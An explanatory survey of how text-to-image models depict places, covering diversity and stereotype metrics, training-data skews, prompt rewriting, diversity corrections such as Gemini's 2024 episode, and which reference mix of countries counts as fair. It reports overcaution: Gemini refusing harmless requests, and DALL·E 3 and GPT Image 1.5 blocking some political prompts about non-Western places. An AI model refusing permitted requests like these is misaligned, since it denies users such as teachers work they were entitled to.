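|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly poor | 60, 30, 10, 0, 0 | 1.50 | 0.36 |
| Polished | 0, 0, 0, 80, 20 | 4.20 | 0.16 |
| Equal shares | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| True to the country | 10, 30, 40, 15, 5 | 2.75 | 0.76 |

The move from "mostly poor" to "polished" greatly improves the average, but the polished set leaves out most of the population because it contains no home below level 4. The diversity score falls because of this omission, which is a strong argument for the researchers' choice to use it.

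Like any Hill number, the score is highest when all categories have equal shares. To get a perfect score, a model would have to depict a fifth of houses as impoverished and a fifth as luxurious in both Japan and Nigeria. The score is useful for detecting a narrow range of depictions, but it is a poor target for models.

Matching the true proportions isn't enough either. A model could draw the right number of poor homes but make them all look alike. It could also match Nigeria's real poverty rate while leaving poor people out of its American images. Together, the two sets would then give the false impression that poverty exists in Nigeria but not in America.

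To widen the range for India, the researchers also wrote prompts that specified a level of affluence, generated more images at the levels each model had underrepresented, and asked people in India to rate the results. The diversity score rose from 0.56 to 0.94 for Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 0.62 to 0.87 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and from 0.52 to 0.88 for FLUX.1. These models could evidently draw a wider range of Indian homes than they did when the prompt named only the country.

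### Telling a stereotype from an accurate regularity

Some repetition is accurate. In Stable Diffusion 3.5's images, 88% of British houses were brick, and brick houses are common in Britain. *GeoDiv* still gives such a set of images a low score because it compares them with an even split of building materials, not with the country's actual housing.

*OASIS Uncovers* (Dehdashtian, Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) defines an attribute as a stereotype when people generally associate it with a group and the images show it more often than it occurs in reality. The score is the share of images with the attribute minus the real share, or zero if the result is negative. Under-representing the attribute may be a bias, but it isn't a stereotype under this definition.

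They generated 2,000 images of people for each nationality with each of three models and used CLIP to detect the attributes.

| Attribute | Real share assumed | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian with a turban | 0.2% | 27.3% | 69.0% | 38.2% |
| Indian with a turban | 2% | 2.2% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Mexican with a moustache | 25% | 77.8% | 34.1% | 84.7% |
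| Mexican with a sombrero | 50% | 56.6% | 17.6% | 58.6% |

The turban results show why real frequencies matter. All three models showed Iranians in turbans far more often than Iranians wear them, but none meaningfully overrepresented turbans among Indians. Dehdashtian and colleagues point out that an even split would be absurd, because half of the Iranians depicted would have to wear a turban.

Their own figures have a similar problem, however. The method is sound, but the accuracy of each score depends on the real-world rate behind it. Where they lacked statistics, they treated the attribute as a choice and assumed a rate of 50%. They therefore assumed that half of all Mexicans wear sombreros, which is why Stable Diffusion 3 gets a sombrero score of zero. If the true rate were 1%, its score would be 16.6 and FLUX.1's would rise from 8.6 to 57.6. They also guessed that half of Mexican men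 have a moustache.

For *ViSAGe*, Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2024) took an existing list of stereotypes about nationalities and kept the 385 attributes that all three of their reviewers thought a picture could show ("sombrero", for example, but not "intelligent"). They then generated 15 images for each of 135 nationalities with Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early model. Annotators saw each image with a mix of listed stereotypes and randomly chosen attributes, and marked the ones that appeared in the image.

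The listed stereotypes were about three times as likely to appear as the random attributes, and for Nigerians they were 27 times as likely. For Swedes and Danes the ratio was infinite because annotators saw none of the random attributes, which suggests that the figures for single countries are unstable.

This comparison separates known stereotypes from arbitrary features, but not from accurate ones. The list for Sudanese people includes "dark", so a faithful portrait of a dark-skinned Sudanese woman would raise the score. Jha and colleagues say they aren't arguing for images free of every listed attribute, and that the right choice depends on the use. To show that a model stereotypes a group, a study would ideally have evidence both that people associate the attribute with the group and that it appears more often in the images than in the real group.

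### When the user asks for something else

Stereotypes about nationality can also override the prompt, as the stereotypes in Dai and colleagues' tests did. Real frequencies can't justify that. Jha and colleagues compared images of "a Bangladeshi person" with images of poor and rich Bangladeshis, and all three sets looked much alike. The three equivalent sets for Swiss people differed clearly.

They call this tendency "stereotypical pull". For 121 of the 135 nationalities, images from the plain prompt were closer to images from prompts that requested a stereotype than to images from prompts that requested something else. This count is weaker evidence than the Bangladeshi example, because an accurate model's plain-prompt images would also be closer to whatever is typical of the country.

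Naming a nationality can also change parts of the picture unrelated to place. Stable Diffusion 3 depicted men in 78% of its images of doctors, but in 98% for "Indian doctor" and 100% for "Iranian doctor". Dehdashtian and colleagues suspect that the developers had balanced the data for doctors in general, which would not cover every combination of job and country. They also used the first step of generation to estimate the finished picture. In their examples for "Iranian person", the estimate showed a turban and beard even when the final image had neither.

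More specific prompts don't necessarily solve the problem. Bayramli, Suleymanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens*, used prompts that named particular buildings, clothes and dishes from ten countries. Three people from each country rated from 1 to 5 how well the images matched the descriptions. For FLUX.1, the United States and the UK scored highest in all three categories. The lowest average in each category was 2.28 for Azerbaijani architecture, 1.55 for South Korean food and 1.54 for Ethiopian clothing.

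With so few raters, the difference between well-represented and under-represented countries was not statistically significant. Bayramli and colleagues classed both South Korea and China as well represented, but China often ranked near the bottom when raters compared the images with real photographs. The study is better evidence that models fail on particular named things than that they do worse on countries with less presence online.

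### The United States as one big city

Flattening also affects the country that models favour most. *AI's Blind Spots* prompted FLUX.1-schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5 for street-view photographs of "USA", each of the 50 states and each state capital, with 150 images per prompt. It then measured the distance between sets of images, using both the average content of each set and how much that content varied. A smaller distance means that two sets are more alike.

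The images of "USA" mostly showed dense, big-city streets. For FLUX.1, they were closest to the images of New Jersey (a distance of 332) and farthest from those of Hawaii (2,595). For Stable Diffusion 3.5, they were closest to the images of Illinois (414) and farthest from those of Arizona (3,353). Both models could draw deserts and mountains when the prompt named the state, and neighbouring states often looked alike, as they should.

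A request for a street view probably favours cities, but city size doesn't explain everything. California has large cities, yet it was among the five states farthest from FLUX.1's depiction of the "USA".

Both models tended to draw some small U.S. state capitals as European towns. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, Bismarck in North Dakota looked German, Pierre in South Dakota looked French, and Olympia in Washington had ancient Greek architecture.

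## Where in the system do the skews arise, and what happens when developers correct them?

Researchers have found evidence that skews can come from the training data, the language of the prompt, the step that rewrites the prompt, and the image model itself. Developers have mostly tried to correct skews by changing the instructions that reach the image model. This takes little effort, but it has caused some obvious errors.

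### Which countries the training captions name

*Where Do Images Come From?* mainly studies training data. The researchers sampled captions for 20 common nouns, such as "house", "kitchen" and "flag", from three large English-language collections: Re-LAION2B-en, DataComp1B and Conceptual Captions 12M. A language model picked out place names, checked them against a database and chose a country, deciding, for example, whether "Cambridge" was in Britain or the United States. On 5,000 captions the researchers had labelled by hand, 91% of the countries it assigned were correct, and it identified 93% of the countries in those labels.

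The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48% of the captions that named a place. African countries accounted for 3.8% and South American countries for 1.8%. In Re-LAION, a country's share of captions correlated at 0.84 with the size of its economy but only 0.26 with its population. Shares also varied by language, with South America's rising to 26.4% in Spanish captions and Japan having the largest share in Japanese ones.

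These figures fit an American default but aren't a direct test of it. More than half of the captions named no place, and for kitchens in Re-LAION the share was 83%. Those captions are the most similar to the prompt "a kitchen", and the method can't be used to determine where their images come from. If people leave out the place when it seems ordinary to them, the unlabelled kitchens could be even more American than the labelled ones. The researchers also didn't retrain a model on a different mix of countries, so the study shows that the data and output match but not that the data caused the output.

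More images of a country don't always mean more varied images. The researchers measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different images in a set. The score is 1 if all the images are identical and equals the number of images if they have nothing in common. Norway appeared in the data more often than Mexico but had a lower score, because its images mostly showed mountains, bridges and scenery.

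The image model seems to lose some of the variety in the data. For the same object and country, web images were on average 2.7 times as diverse as images from Stable Diffusion 1.3, an early model trained on LAION's English captions. Part of the gap may come from framing, since many generated images were close-ups. Still, adding photographs of Nigeria to the training data might not be enough to produce a wider range of Nigerian kitchens.

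### When the language outweighs the request

The language of a prompt can change the picture even when the meaning stays the same. In *SoS*, Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026) used seven open models to generate pictures of people from 171 cultures, with prompts such as "a photo of a German woman". Native speakers translated the English prompts into 13 other languages.

The researchers converted every image into an embedding, then calculated an average embedding for each culture and for each language. An image's score is

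similarity to the average for the named culture − similarity to the average for the prompt's language

A negative score means the language had more influence than the request. Six of the seven models had negative averages, from −0.007 to −0.048. The exception was AltDiffusion, a multilingual model, at 0.05. These averages are small on a scale from −1 to 1, but the effect is easy to see in some images. One Stable Diffusion model included trees in more than 68% of its images from Finnish prompts, although the prompts asked for people from all over the world.

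Some of this effect arises in the text encoder, which converts the prompt into numbers. Holtermann and colleagues generated images from successive layers of the encoder in two models and found that the influence of the prompt's language grew mostly in the later layers. AltDiffusion's images leaned toward the prompt's language only for Hindi, Amharic and Finnish, which its developers had not explicitly included in its training. An encoder with little training in a language may detect which language it is but miss much of the prompt's meaning. That would also fit the results of Wei and colleagues, who found that the Chinese models they tested produced similar faces for Chinese and English prompts.

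### What prompt revision adds

Urman and colleagues built the WORLDVIEW benchmark to study how commercial systems rewrite prompts, separately from the images they produce. It has 280 everyday subjects in 14 domains, such as housing, work and policing. Each subject appears once in English with no place named, and once for each of 31 pairs of a language and a place, such as French and Cameroon. The researchers submitted the resulting 8,960 prompts, in 15 languages, to DALL·E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT Image 1.5 and collected the rewritten versions.

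The markedness score measures the distance in meaning between the rewritten prompts with and without a named place. Germany had the third-lowest score, after the United States and the United Kingdom. Language can't fully explain that order, because the prompts for Australia and India were also in English but scored higher than the German ones. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, scored highest, at up to 0.47, and Middle Eastern and North African contexts were close behind.

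A high markedness score could simply mean that the system added appropriate local detail. The flattening score is meant to detect a small set of words that the system adds whatever the subject. The researchers list the words that the rewriting added for each context and find the distinctive ones, which are common there but rare elsewhere. They then average two figures:

- Prevalence is the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive to the context.
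- Spread is the share of prompts that contain at least one of the ten most distinctive words.

Swiss and Nordic contexts scored highest. All three Swiss contexts were above 0.48, and Finland with Swedish reached 0.55 in GPT Image 1.5. Only 15–22% of the added vocabulary in these contexts was distinctive, but the top ten words, such as "snow", "alpine" and "chalet", appeared in 77–96% of the prompts.

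The exact ranking depends partly on the formula. Urman and colleagues say that only high prevalence and high spread together indicate flattening, but a simple average lets a high value on one offset a low value on the other. A context with a prevalence of 0.20 and a spread of 0.90 scores 0.55, while a context with 0.50 on both scores 0.50. A geometric mean would reverse the order, with scores of 0.42 and 0.50.

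The added words are easier to interpret. For Egypt, the rewriting added "pyramid", "sphinx", "pharaonic" and "hieroglyph", and for Mexico it added "sombrero", "mariachi" and "cactus". DALL·E 3 turned "a person doing sports in Egypt" into a runner beside the Nile with the pyramids in the background. For an opposition politician in Australia, it added the Sydney Opera House and a koala.

The researchers judged which words were stereotypes by reading the lists, without checking how common the things they describe are in real life. This omission matters little for the koala but more for "thobe", a robe that many Saudi men wear every day. The evidence that the rewriting repeats the same words is therefore stronger than the evidence that each of those words is a stereotype.

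### Giving both prompts to the same model

Urman and colleagues tested whether the rewriting changes the images by giving the original prompts and GPT Image 1.5's rewritten versions to two open models that have no rewriting step, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2-dev. They kept all other settings the same. A vision-language model then described each image, and the researchers compared the words in the descriptions.

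Some details were distinctive of a country's images only when the prompts had been rewritten: kangaroos and the outback for Australia, pubs and cobblestones for the United Kingdom, and marigolds and the Taj Mahal for India. India was a partial exception, because the image models added bindis, dhotis and curry even without rewriting. With rewriting, average flattening rose from 0.75 to 0.86 in SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 in FLUX.2.

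This is good evidence that rewriting can cause stereotyped images, but the main test covered only four English-speaking contexts (the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India) and one small rewriting model. In a follow-up on Switzerland that separated the effect of rewriting from that of translation, rewriting also added things like lederhosen and fondue. The tests didn't include equally detailed but less stereotyped rewritten prompts, so they can't separate the effect of rewriting in general from the effect of this system's particular wording.

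Image models add stereotypes as well. Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, asked DALL·E 3 for images of a couple cooking at home and a group playing soccer, for each of 208 countries. The prompt rewriting added the word "traditional" to 88% of the cooking prompts but only 4% of the soccer prompts. Yet 53% of the cooking images and 27% of the soccer images showed someone in traditional clothing. Some of the rewritten soccer prompts may have named a garment without calling it traditional, but the image model probably added much of the clothing. The pictures of Vienna that Liu and colleagues collected were also less varied than the rewritten prompts.

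### Testing the whole system

A test of the image model alone can therefore miss a skew that users will see. A developer who tried "a politician in Australia" on FLUX.2 might conclude that the model doesn't tend to add kangaroos, and then release it with a rewriting step that adds them to the prompt. A test of the final images would find the kangaroos but not show which component introduced them, so the developer might retrain the image model when the rewriting instructions were at fault.

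The most informative test would be to save the original prompt, the rewritten prompt and the image, and then run both prompts on the same image model. Outsiders can't always do this. Urman and colleagues had to leave out xAI's system because it stopped returning the rewritten prompts around March 2026. Developers can also change how prompts are rewritten without changing the image model, so a result may go out of date even if the model's name stays the same.

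### Instructions to show a range of people

Most documented corrections concern people, not places. In July 2022, OpenAI added a step to DALL·E 2 for prompts that described a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter". In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change.

In the next model, DALL·E 3, OpenAI corrected for skews by rewriting prompts. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes a tendency to show people who appear white, female and young, and a generally Western point of view. OpenAI tuned the rewriting to describe a wider range of people, but acknowledged that the result might not match the population of any particular culture or region. Early versions also overcorrected, sometimes adding people to scenes or giving human characteristics to things that weren't human.

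An instruction to vary the people in a prompt can reduce a demographic default without affecting a regional one. In one rewritten prompt in WORLDVIEW, DALL·E 3 turned "a family" into an East Asian mother, a white father and three children, one Black, one South Asian and one Middle Eastern. They were having a picnic in a park, with a checked blanket, sandwiches and a jug of lemonade. The people were varied, but the setting would suit an American advertisement.

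Correcting a skew can also give users something they didn't want. *ChatGPT image bias*, a newsletter article (Popular AI, 2026), describes a developer who asked for an image of a child named Kate making pizza with friends. The rewritten prompt gave the children five different ethnic identities, and the developer asked whether ethnicity could be left unspecified.

### Gemini in February 2024

Google had a more serious version of this problem with its Gemini chatbot. At the start of February 2024, Google gave Gemini an image generator, built on its Imagen 2 model, that could draw people. Users soon found that it added people of various races to historical groups that had not included them. MobileSyrup, a technology news site, cited images of Nazi-era German soldiers and the US Founding Fathers. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported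 that critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke". Google paused the generation of images of people within three weeks of the launch.

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, wrote that the company had tuned Gemini's image generation to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world. He said the tuning didn't account for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. Separately, the model had become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

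It is unclear from the account which part of the system Google had tuned, but it does show why a system can't rely only on whether a prompt mentions race. Neither "a football player" nor "a Founding Father" specifies race, so such a system would treat them alike, even though a football player can be of any race and the Founding Fathers were white.

A correction for places could cause the same error. If a developer rotated through the world's countries whenever a prompt didn't name one, "a kitchen" would no longer produce an American kitchen by default. But the rotation would also change "a kitchen during the Blitz", which names no country but should still look British.

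### The factuality tax

Later in 2024, *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues) measured how much such instructions reduce historical accuracy. Its benchmark has 756 groups from real events, each labeled with the races or genders of the people who took part. GPT-4o produced the labels from Wikipedia passages, and two people checked a sample and found about 93% of it correct.

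The researchers asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 to draw each group, with and without an instruction to be diverse. A classifier then assigned each face to one of seven racial categories. The table gives DALL·E 3's results on race, using the instruction that people of any race could have the role. "Excess groups" is how many more racial categories appear in the average image than in the historical group.

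| Prompt | Most common group, accuracy | Groups present, accuracy | Excess groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 77.4% | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| Diversity instruction | 72.2% | 56.4% | 2.2 |
| Diversity instruction and retrieved facts | 81.1% | 69.5% | 1.0 |

The instruction made the images less accurate, but they were already inaccurate without it. DALL·E 3 rewrites prompts for diversity by default, so the first row probably includes some correction already. The accuracy scores are also inflated, because they count every category that the image correctly leaves out. An image whose most common race is wrong can still get five of the seven categories right, or 71%, so a score of 72% is poor.

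Wan and colleagues report that diversity instructions increased the gap from the true level of diversity by 182% on average. This average combines increases of about 50% and 63% for race with increases of more than 300% for gender, where the initial gap was small. Some of the excess racial groups may be classifier errors, since one misread face adds a group to the image.

The last row of the table shows the proposed remedy. Before the system draws anything, a language model looks up who took part in the event and adds that information to the prompt. This reduced the errors below their original level. The test favours the method somewhat, because both the retrieved facts and the benchmark's labels come from Wikipedia. The method would also help less with ordinary scenes, since Wikipedia is unlikely to list who was at a particular picnic.

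Later systems have more ways to avoid the problem. ChatGPT Images 2.0 can search the web before it generates an image, which could serve the same purpose as the retrieved facts. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's March 2025 system card said that the system should follow a user's explicit preferences. That would help users who state them, but when a prompt mentions the Founding Fathers, the system still has to recognise what the prompt implies.

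### Steering the model toward variety

Flattening needs a different kind of correction, because the user has already named the place. Askari Hemmat, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Geo-diversity of Generated Images with Contextualized Vendi Score Guidance*, changed how a diffusion model generates images without retraining it. Their method keeps a store of the images it has already made for a prompt. As the model removes noise from the next one, the method repeatedly estimates what the finished image will look like and adjusts it in two ways:

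1. It pushes the image toward whatever would most increase the Vendi score of the stored set, so that the new image differs from the earlier ones.
2. It pulls the image toward a few real photographs of the object, by reducing the Vendi score of the new image and the photographs together.

The researchers tested this on prompts such as "dog in Africa" and compared the results with photographs from GeoDE.

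| Method | Precision (realism) | Recall (coverage) | CLIPScore (match with prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 0.413 | 0.337 | 0.242 |
| Push toward variety only | 0.349 | 0.470 | 0.180 |
| Both adjustments, with two real photographs | 0.424 | 0.493 | 0.254 |

Pushing for variety alone covered more of the real range but made the images less realistic and less faithful to the prompt. Using real photographs fixed both problems. But these photographs came from the same collection as the test images, which probably raised the scores. A developer would also need suitable photographs for every object and region, and poorly chosen ones could replace one narrow depiction of a place with another.

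The Vendi score also does not distinguish geographic variety from any other kind. Ten dogs of different colours in the same dusty yard could score well. Because the method compares each new image with earlier ones, it does little for someone who asks for a single picture.

### Guessing the user's place, or asking

Developers could also localise images by choosing the setting from the user's location or language. A user in Lagos who typed "a kitchen" would get a Nigerian one. The survey by Basu and colleagues suggests this could help, since residents gave higher ratings when the prompt named their country.

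Localising adds a place name to a prompt that had none, so it can replace a default with flattening. The user in Lagos might get a narrow, poor version of a Nigerian kitchen instead of an American kitchen, and a user in Zurich might get a chalet. Localising would have both benefits and drawbacks until models depict the named places better.

The system can also guess wrong. A prompt in French could come from Cameroon, Morocco, Switzerland or France, and someone in Osaka may be illustrating a story set in Chicago. Holtermann and colleagues suggest that how much to localise an image should depend on the prompt. The prompt's language might reasonably affect the image for "house of the president", but "a medieval knight" should look the same in every language.

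The system can avoid guessing by asking the user. "Where is this kitchen?" is a reasonable question if the answer will change the picture and the user cares about it. But asking adds a step, and when a program requests thousands of images, there may be nobody to answer. The system also can't ask about everything it has to fill in, such as the city, the decade and the household's income. It could instead offer several pictures in different settings, as Hutchinson and colleagues proposed, and let the user pick one.

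Users can also correct the setting after the image is generated. OpenAI describes ChatGPT Images 2.5 as better at changing a picture's setting while keeping its other details, which should make an unwanted default quicker to fix. Like a clarifying question, editing helps only if the model can draw the place the user wants, and someone who asks for Lagos may still get the same kitchen twenty times.

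## What mix of places would be fair?

A developer who wants to correct a default has to decide what the images should show instead. Research on algorithmic fairness has precise definitions of equal treatment between groups that could supply a target. One of them, equal quality of service, fits image generators well. The others can be applied only after someone has chosen a mix of places to aim for, and that choice largely determines the result.

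### Borrowing definitions from loan decisions

Researchers developed most definitions of group fairness for decisions about people, such as who gets a loan. Let *D* = 1 mean that the bank grants the loan and *R* = 1 that the applicant would repay it. Let *Q* be how well the service works for a customer, and let *a* and *b* be two groups.

- Demographic parity: Pr(*D* = 1 | *a*) = Pr(*D* = 1 | *b*). Both groups get loans at the same rate.
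- Equal error rates: Pr(*D* = 1 | *R*, *a*) = Pr(*D* = 1 | *R*, *b*), both for people who would repay and for people who wouldn't.
- Equal quality of service: average *Q* in *a* = average *Q* in *b*.

The definitions were made for decisions about people, so they have to be adapted for images such as a picture of a kitchen. The survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham et al., 2026) found that demographic parity usually becomes a uniform target, such as half men and half women regardless of the real proportions. For places, that means drawing every country equally often.

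Equal error rates are harder to translate. Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, did it for systems that rebuild a sharp image from a blurred one. One such system, PULSE, had turned a blurred photo of Barack Obama into a white man. Their version is

Pr(output shows *a* | original shows *a*) = Pr(output shows *b* | original shows *b*)

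*Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* (2024) offers this definition for any generator that starts from an input, including a text prompt. For "a kitchen", the original would be the kitchen the user had in mind. But a user thinking of Lagos and a user thinking of Chicago type the same words, so the model is equally likely to draw a Nigerian kitchen for both. The error rates can then be equal only if the model draws kitchens from every country equally often, which is demographic parity again.

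Jalal and colleagues also define proportional representation, in which each group's share of the outputs equals its share of the originals. For kitchens, the images would match the mix users have in mind. They prove that no system can satisfy both proportional representation and equal error rates when one group is a majority and the inputs don't fully distinguish it from the rest. For example, if users all enter the same prompt and 70% of them are thinking of an American kitchen, proportional representation requires 70% American kitchens, while equal error rates require the same share for every country.

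### Equal service for equal effort

Equal quality of service avoids this problem because it compares users with one another. Nobody has to say what mix of kitchens the model should draw, only whether people in each country get a usable image for about the same effort. One way to measure it is

*S*(*c*) = Pr(a user in country *c* gets a usable image within *k* attempts)

The limit *k* matters because people give up. In *I Prompt, it Generates, we Negotiate* (2025), a study of people making visual stories with AI, one participant said a tool wasn't handy if it took more than three tries. If each attempt has a 70% chance of working, 97% of users succeed within three tries, compared with 49% if the chance is 20%. The real gap could be wider, since failures tend to repeat. For example, another participant asked for a Lunar New Year dinner, described the foods and customs in detail, and kept getting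 something closer to Christmas.

Effort also includes the words a user has to add. Rege, Nie and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CuRe* with 300 cultural items from 64 countries. In their example of banku, a Ghanaian dumpling, the name alone produced an image of a bank, the name with "Ghana" produced a man, and food appeared only when "dumpling" was added. Ghanaian viewers still thought the food looked like a generic dumpling.

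Rege and colleagues also turned this into an automatic score, which compares images made from an item's name with images made from its category. Pierogi scored 0.83 and banku 0.49, which suggests the model could draw pierogi from the name alone. The score takes little compute, but a model that drew every dumpling alike would also do well, so the score can't replace asking users whether the image is good.

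The ratings that Basu and colleagues collected allow a rough comparison of how well text-to-image models serve users in different countries. When prompts named the participant's country, average ratings ranged from 3.10 in New Zealand to 3.83 in Mexico, with the United States 12th of 27. Leaving out the country barely lowered Americans' ratings, so they could get similarly rated images with less effort.

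Some users get nothing usable. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), Nigerian evaluators reported that none of the generated breakfasts met their expectations, which would put *S* at zero for that task. Systems also refuse some requests. Urman and colleagues retried each refused prompt up to five times. DALL·E 3 still blocked 152 of the 8,960 prompts, GPT Image 1.5 blocked 105, and Imagen 4 blocked none. The blocked prompts were disproportionately political ones about non-Western or authoritarian places. The overall rates are under 2%, but a teacher preparing a lesson on politics in one of those places could face a much higher rate.

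Equal service has limits too. A model could serve everyone equally badly, and people in some countries may rate more generously. Smith and colleagues point out that most comparisons of this kind implicitly aim for a gap of exactly zero, which makes it hard to tell unfairness from noise, so an evaluator should set a tolerance beforehand. The measure also leaves out people who see the images but never use the tool.

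### Five possible references

Judging whether a mix of places is fair requires a reference distribution, and the fairness literature rarely defends one. Smith and colleagues found that researchers mostly don't justify their targets. *FairGen* (2025) describes a method for steering a model toward any chosen mix but treats the definition of a fair mix as out of scope. The review by Liu and colleagues leaves open how much geographic diversity to expect.

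A fair reference mix is harder to choose for a general-purpose system. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) note in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that fairness work on tasks such as predicting reoffending usually concerns one jurisdiction, whose population serves as the reference. A model that anyone can use for anything has no such default population. For places, there are at least five possible references.

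Giving every country an equal share requires no data and favours no country, but it ignores size, and the result depends on what counts as a country. The list that Liu and colleagues used for their forest images even includes Antarctica. When Sudan split in 2011, the same people and houses would have gone from one share to two.

Dividing images by population gives each person equal weight, rather than each country. This makes sense for things that most households have, such as kitchens, but much less sense for beaches. Small countries would also almost disappear. India and China together would get more than a third of the images, and New Zealand about one in 1,500.

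Matching the real distribution of the object is probably the easiest choice to defend as accurate. Forest cover is a natural reference for the prompt "a forest", as car ownership is for "a car". For weddings or festivals, good worldwide figures may not exist. Matching real figures also carries existing inequality into the images, since rich countries have more cars per person. The "real" distribution can also be a American one. Smith and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Naik and Nushi in which only 8 of 43 occupations came within 5% of their real demographic shares. Those shares came from US workforce statistics, so using them to judge a worldwide product would build a regional default into the test.

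A company might prefer a mix of places that matches its user base, because those are the people it serves. But that mix depends on how one counts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT's Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026) reports that India ranks first for ChatGPT. Voronoi's *Ranked* (2026) counts visits to AI websites in 2025 and puts the United States first with 21.4%, more than twice India's share, but it excludes mobile apps.

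The mix also changes if we count images instead of people. Rediff's *ChatGPT Image Generation Crosses 1 Billion Milestone In India* (2026) reports that Indian users made over a billion images within a month of ChatGPT Images 2.0's release. CNN Indonesia's *Nomor 1 di Asean, Orang Indonesia Bikin 9 Juta Gambar AI* (2026) reports that Gemini users in Indonesia make nearly 9 million a day. Neither figure is a worldwide share, but both suggest that an American default poorly matches the people who make the images.

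The last candidate is the user's own location. Anthis and colleagues mention a similar option for search results, where the mix of men and women shown for "CEO" could match the figures for where the searcher lives. A local default is probably the most useful choice for someone who wants a picture of ordinary life nearby. But Americans would rarely see kitchens from other countries unless they asked, and the default would be wrong whenever the user had another place in mind.

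Researchers also compare a model's output with its own training data to test whether the model exaggerates the skew it learned. This comparison can't show whether the mix is fair. For example, Open Images, an older photo collection, is 32% American and 1% Chinese according to Liu and colleagues' review, and a model that copied those shares exactly would get a perfect score.

### One model, several verdicts

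Suppose there are three countries, and a model's kitchens are 80% from A, 15% from B and 5% from C. Total variation distance is a standard way to compare two mixes. If *p* is a country's share of the images and *q* is its share of the reference, the distance is

½ × (sum of |*p* − *q*| over all countries)

This is the share of images that would have to move to a different country for the mixes to match. The reference figures below are invented. The one for the object itself uses cars, and the comparison assumes that the model's images of cars have the same 80/15/5 split as its images of kitchens.

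| Reference | A | B | C | Distance from 80/15/5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.70 |
| Equal shares | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.47 |
| Cars owned | 50% | 35% | 15% | 0.30 |
| Users | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.10 |

The model looks very skewed when compared with population, since 70 of every 100 images show the wrong country, but it looks nearly fair when compared with its users. An evaluator who allowed a distance of up to 0.15 would pass the model on one row and fail it on the other three.

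Changing the distance formula makes much less difference. In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) add up the squared differences instead. That gives about 0.76 for population, 0.33 for equal shares, 0.14 for cars and 0.02 for users, so the ranking stays the same.

Under the user reference, a model can look fairer because it has driven users away. If every user in C got fed up and left, the remaining users would be about 78% from A and 22% from B, and the model's distance would fall from 0.10 to 0.07.

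Sample size matters when the distance is small. A model that matched its users perfectly would still, by chance, have an average distance of about 0.05 in a sample of 100 images and about 0.08 in a sample of 30.

Nizam and Davis's system, which they tested on skin tone, lets the user declare a reference, such as equal shares, national figures, worldwide figures or the user's own numbers, instead of trying to find the correct one. A language model looks up the statistics and gives its sources and a confidence score, and the system uses equal shares when it finds nothing reliable. Declaring a reference doesn't make it fair, but it lets anyone who disagrees see what was chosen. Studies of places would be much better if they also declared their reference.

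### Where the borders go

The distance also depends on how the regions are drawn, which is known as the modifiable areal unit problem. *Spatial Fairness* (Saxena, Horn and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to work from 1934 and divides it into a scale effect, caused by the size of the regions, and a zonal effect, caused by where their borders run, as in gerrymandering.

In the three-country example, the distance is 0.70 when population is the reference. Merging A and B into one region makes the outputs 95/5 and the reference 70/30, which lowers the distance to 0.25. Merging A and C gives 0.45, and merging B and C leaves it at 0.70, though the images are the same each time. Merging regions can never increase this distance, so a developer who wanted a good score could report by continent.

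Regions that are too large or badly placed can hide a problem. *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (2026) gives an example with 52 people, of whom 24 get a favourable decision. The split looks fairly even overall, but in one area 90% are turned down. An audit using a single set of districts could split up that area and miss the problem. Saxena and colleagues recommend reporting fairness results at several scales and under several plausible sets of borders. For images, that could mean reporting the distance by country, UN sub-region and continent.

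Parity is also difficult because it depends on whether we count regions or the countries within them. Jalal and colleagues prove that a system can't have equal error rates for both {white, Asian} and {white, South Asian, East Asian} unless it can perfectly tell South Asians from East Asians in its inputs. Similarly, if a model draws only Nigerian, American and Canadian kitchens, equal shares for Africa and North America would make half of them Nigerian, but equal shares for the three countries would make only a third Nigerian. Places also overlap, since a kitchen in Istanbul could count toward Europe, Turkey or the Middle East.

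Proportional representation avoids this problem because, as Jalal and colleagues show, a system can satisfy it for every grouping at once by drawing at random from the originals that could have produced the input. An image generator would draw at random from the kitchens people have in mind when they type "a kitchen". That would settle the argument about borders, but it needs a record of what users were picturing, which is much harder to get than a census.

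Some borders are also disputed. Urman and colleagues include Taiwan and Palestine in their benchmark because people ask for pictures of both, and they call every entry a "context" instead of a "country" to avoid taking a position on sovereignty. This works for comparing rewritten prompts one context at a time, but it helps less with equal shares, because someone still has to decide whether Taiwan gets its own share or part of China's.

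### Places and protected attributes

Fairness research in the United States often starts from characteristics that the law protects, including national origin. Liu and colleagues' review lists it among the attributes protected by the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and Saxena and colleagues add employment law. These laws protect people, such as tenants, borrowers and job applicants. A kitchen in a generated picture has no national origin in that sense, and setting it in Ohio doesn't deny anyone housing, credit or a job.

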